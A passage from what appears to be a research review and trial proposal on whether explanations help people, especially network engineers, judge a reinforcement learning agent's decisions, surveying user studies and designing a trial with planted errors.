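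Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An engineer may trust the slicing agent but override it because a manager insists, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of which of the agent's actions people accept and reject.

Here is an invented example in which an operator reviews 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
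|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 | 18 |
| All decisions accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Right decisions rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 77 |

The explanations make the operator more willing to accept both right and wrong decisions. Acceptance rises from 80 to 93, which a study of trust might report as a success, but correct judgements (right decisions accepted plus wrong ones rejected) fall from 80 to 77.

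The number of correct judgements understates much of the harm, because the operator catches only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10. If accepting a wrong decision is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 to 18 × 5 + 5 = 95. Accepting all 100 decisions without checking them would give a total of 100.

Without explanations, the operator accepted 80% of the decisions of an agent that was right 80% of the time. Lee and See call such a match between trust and capability calibration. They add that trust should also have resolution, meaning it changes clearly when capability changes, and specificity, meaning it applies to a particular function or moment. The operator's trust matched the agent's capability perfectly on average, but the operator still accepted half of the agent's errors. An engineer who reviews a slicing agent needs to trust it when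 the buffer is empty and distrust it when the counter has failed, so researchers have to measure trust for each decision.

Appearance can also raise trust. Lee and See cite research in which a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid blindly if it included detailed pictures. A polished dashboard might have the same effect on engineers.

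### What people learn from explanations

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. In their own study, 100 people recruited online had to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pacman. The four possible goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life quickly. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

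| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. This is a fair baseline because the researchers paired every game situation with explanations from all four agents, so people couldn't identify the agent from the situation alone.

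People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. They rated the forecast lowest, although it produced the second-highest accuracy. Confidence was also a poor predictor of accuracy when people used the sentence, with 20.8% of "very confident" answers correct, compared with 28.6% of "unconfident" ones. It was a better predictor with the video, where 60.3% of "very confident" answers and 31.2% of "unconfident" ones were correct.

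The forecast's 34.9% depends heavily on one easy goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs, and half of the people identified it correctly. For the other goals, people did little better than chance. An engineer would probably learn more from a forecast of buffer sizes in kilobytes than from one in units of reward.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether it matters which moments people see. They assigned 133 people to one of four kinds of video summary of Pacman agents. The summaries showed either randomly chosen moments or varied moments at which the agent valued its best action far above the second best, each with or without saliency maps. People then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf and earned a bonus for picking the better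 one.

With random moments, people chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With selected moments they reached 70%, a statistically significant improvement. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy to 65% for random moments and 71% for selected ones, but neither gain was significant. In a second task, people named the objects that mattered most to each agent. The average score was 1.5 with random moments, 2.5 with selected moments, and 0.73 with random moments plus maps.

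In the pilot studies, the highlighting covered many areas of the map when an agent hadn't yet learned what was important. Some people misread this as a sign of a good agent, because it seemed to consider more information. An engineer could make the same mistake with SHAP scores spread evenly over nine groups of KPIs.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Olson and colleagues that, unlike the two studies above, asked people to find a fault. The agent played Space Invaders but couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactuals, which were changed game situations in which the agent would have acted differently. This is encouraging, although the participants had to diagnose a single constant flaw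 rather than pick out the bad decisions of an agent that is usually right.

### What ratings miss

Mishra and colleagues had ten computer science students compare PolicyExplainer with text explanations. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer, and they rated it significantly higher for understanding and for increasing their trust. Three HIV researchers who tried it on drug recommendations also found it easy to use.

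Students took 40 to 59 seconds on average to say they had understood an explanation with PolicyExplainer, depending on the type of question, and 56 to 98 seconds with text. But they gave up on several of the text trials, so the times aren't comparable. The researchers also didn't test whether the students had understood correctly, so a quick misunderstanding would have counted as a success.

One of the agents was a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered them one at a time. The explanations helped the students make sense of this odd behaviour. A supervisor would also need to notice that the robot was wasting trips, and ratings of understanding don't show whether the students noticed this.

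Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that play the maze game Amidar. They had found that their agent played well only in situations nearly identical to those in its training, and that removing a single enemy made it play worse. In the study, 18 people watched three agents, with or without an explanation. The explanation showed how accurate the agent's value estimates were, how closely the situation resembled its training, and how it would perform if the game changed slightly.

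The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in trust, but the results section does not support this. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without, a difference the paper describes as not significant (p = 0.058). That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The reported degrees of freedom are also more consistent with 12 participants than with 18.

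Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02, but the acceptance questions were about whether the interface was useful and easy to use, not whether people would accept the agent. People who saw explanations also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others, and predicted the agents' performance only slightly better. So the study shows that people liked the interface, but not that they became better at judging the agents. Higher trust might even have been a mistake, because the agent was so brittle.

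Ratings and performance can improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people who saw a new kind of explanation answered more prediction questions correctly and also rated the explanations higher. But ratings alone can't show whether people's predictions have improved. In *CausalXRL*, people gave the explanations an average rating of 4.63 for helping them understand what the agents were doing. They were also asked whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, which can be tested by having them predict those moves.

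### Wrong ideas that survive a correct explanation

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) looks back on the team's work in DARPA's explainable AI research programme. In their final study, people played a small StarCraft 2 battle and could hand some of the fighting to an AI helper. The researchers had "poisoned" the helpers to fail in certain situations. One helper stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

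People arrived with strong expectations from commercial games, and many kept them. Some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures, although it performed poorly in only about a third of the rounds. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, for example by saying it was scared of big enemies.

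Engineers could make similar mistakes with a slicing agent. An engineer who sees the agent remove six blocks from an apparently empty slice may assume that it knows the factory's shift is over, as a colleague would. If the explanation is that a counter read zero, the engineer may treat this as a clumsy description of the same reasoning and approve the cut.

The explanations eventually helped. People got better at choosing when to use the helper, and some learned to lure enemies out of the area that triggered its failure. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But people needed considerable support, which included reading the explanations aloud, reflecting on what they meant, and comparing stark examples of good and bad behaviour. Operators who add an explanation panel to a dashboard without training may not see the same improvement.

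The earlier Amidar agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and its reactions to small changes followed no consistent pattern. The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. An accurate explanation of such an agent should lower people's trust in it, so the explanation would fail in a study that measures success only by increased trust.

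### How people misread probabilities

Explanations often contain probabilities, and people can misjudge the agent even when the figures are correct. Guo uses prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people make risky choices, to explain why people prefer a guaranteed 100 Mbps to a 90% chance of 120 Mbps. The second option has a higher expected value, 108 Mbps, if the remaining 10% chance is of getting nothing.

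The gamble has the higher average if its chance of success is above 100/120, or about 83%. An engineer who treats a 90% chance as 80% would value the gamble at 96 Mbps and reject it.

When losses are likely, people tend to do the opposite and take the risk. Suppose one action will certainly leave 100 kilobytes waiting in a buffer, while another has a 90% chance of leaving 120 kilobytes and a 10% chance of leaving none. The second is worse on average, at 108 kilobytes, but an engineer may prefer it for the chance of avoiding the backlog. So the same engineer could override the agent for taking too many risks with bitrates and too few with buffers.

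Researchers can first ask engineers how many times in 100 the gamble would succeed, to tell whether those who choose the certain rate misread the probability or reasonably prefer less risk. An engineer who answers 90 and still chooses the certain rate has read the figure correctly and prefers less risk.

Warnings are also easy to misread when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and a warning appears for 90% of the wrong actions and 10% of the right ones. The warning appears for 18 wrong actions and 98 right ones, so only about 16% of the flagged actions are wrong. An engineer who mistakes 90% for the chance that a flagged action is wrong will override far too many actions.

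Lee and See report that people assess risks differently when they see frequency counts or specific cases instead of percentages without context. An engineer who reads "Of the last 116 flagged actions, 18 were wrong" at least knows what the figure refers to. A trial should use the format that engineers will see in service, because its results may not apply to other formats.

### What is missing: network engineers and real faults

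No published trial appears to have tested whether explanations help network engineers judge a reinforcement learning agent's actions during real faults. The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) finds that researchers who predict network KPIs often treat explainability as an add-on and don't connect it to operators' decisions.

Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, come closest in their choice of participants. They gave a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 to 105 engineers who were building and running a demonstration network of about 700 devices at an exhibition in Japan. The chatbot could search design documents, read trouble tickets and run commands on network equipment. Engineers rated 389 of its 4,007 responses, and 68.1% of the ratings were positive.

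That figure is weak evidence of how well engineers judge an automated system. They left about 90% of the responses unrated, and they could rate a plausible but wrong answer as helpful. Ratings also varied with preparation. Only 43.8% of those from equipment vendors' specialists were positive, and Nakamura and Eguchi suggest that this group had been told less about what the chatbot could do. The study had no comparison group or planted errors, and the chatbot answered questions instead of controlling the network.

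*Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026) deals with a task closer to approving an agent's action. An engineer supervises a model that predicts the signal quality of optical connections before they are set up. When a prediction looks unusual, a language model turns its SHAP scores into sentences for the engineer. But the signal-quality model makes single predictions, while a slicing agent's actions change the measurements it receives next.

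### A trial with planted errors

A direct test would give engineers logged decisions from a slicing agent, some of them wrong, and ask whether to approve or override each one. The researchers would plant the errors so that they know the correct answers:

| Planted error | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed counter | Replace the low-latency buffer readings with zeros and rerun the agent | Override, and check the counter |
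| Late measurements | Give the agent readings from 30 seconds earlier | Override, and check the data feed |
| Badly chosen reward | Retrain a copy with too little weight on the low-latency slice | Override, and correct the weights |
| Unlucky draw | Pick a harmful action that the agent had a low probability of choosing | Override, with no repair needed |

Each planted error needs to be paired with a correct decision that looks similar, such as a cut made when the buffer really was empty. Otherwise, engineers could score well by rejecting every large cut.

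A false reading doesn't always lead to a wrong action, so the researchers have to check each case. They can run an emulator many times with the agent's action and many times with the main alternative, always from the same starting point, and keep only the cases where one action is clearly better. They should judge the actions by how well the slices' service guarantees are met, not by the agent's reward, because in some cases the reward itself is faulty.

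Engineers would be randomly assigned to three groups, with equal training and the same KPIs and proposed action. The first group would get no explanation. The second would get explanations that had already passed tests of faithfulness. The third would get equally long and polished text that describes the current KPIs but not the agent's reasons. If the second and third groups do equally well, explaining the agent's reasons helped no more than a readable summary of the KPIs.

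Each engineer could review 40 decisions in two hours, ten of them wrong. To detect an increase in errors caught from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about 93 independent judgements of wrong decisions. But an engineer who catches one error is more likely to catch another. A correlation of 0.2 between judgements by the same engineer multiplies the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 260. That requires 27 engineers in each of the three groups, or 81 in total, which is a lot but fewer than the 105 who took part in Nakamura and Eguchi's study.

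The trial needs three main measures:

- **Errors caught:** the share of wrong decisions that engineers override. In the invented example, explanations reduced this from 50% to 10%.
- **Wrong overrides:** the share of right decisions that engineers override. In the example, this fell from 12.5% to about 6%, which shows why neither share is enough alone.
- **Time taken:** the time to reach a decision, with every unfinished case counted at the full time limit so that giving up doesn't look fast.

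Before each answer, engineers should also state the probability $p$ that the agent's action is right. The Brier score measures how good these estimates are over $n$ decisions:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. An engineer who gives a wrong action a 90% chance of being right adds 0.81 to the sum, while one who gives it 60% adds 0.36. Because 30 of the 40 actions are right, someone who always answers 75% would score 0.1875. That person would be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell right actions from wrong ones, so explanations should help engineers score clearly below that.

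After each override, the engineer should also say what needs repair. An engineer who rejects the cut but blames the reward weights instead of the failed counter would retrain a sound agent and leave the fault in place. To test repair itself, Rachum and colleagues have planned but not yet run a benchmark in which an AI coding agent tries to fix deliberately broken agents with the help of different explanation methods or none. One of the planned faults is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, which resembles the failed counter. The benchmark could rule out weak methods before a trial takes up engineers' time, but a method that helps a language model may not help a person.

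The researchers should set the pass marks in advance. For example, they could require the group given explanations to catch a share of errors at least 15 percentage points higher than either other group, with wrong overrides rising by no more than 3 points and the median decision taking no more than a minute longer. An operator whose engineers have only seconds to act would need a stricter time limit. A trust questionnaire at the end can show whether people's impressions match their results, but it should not count towards a pass.

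A quarter of the decisions in this trial are wrong, far more than an operator would tolerate in service. Engineers who expect errors look harder for them. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed automation failures but caught almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Highly experienced pilots did no better, and making the failures rare did not change the result.

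A second phase should therefore run for several weeks during normal work, with perhaps one planted error in every 200 proposals. The agent would run in shadow mode, so no planted action could reach a customer. If each of the 27 engineers in a group reviewed 400 proposals, the group would see 54 planted errors. That is too few to detect a small benefit, but enough to show whether a large benefit seen in the two-hour session persists when engineers are busy and the agent is almost always right.
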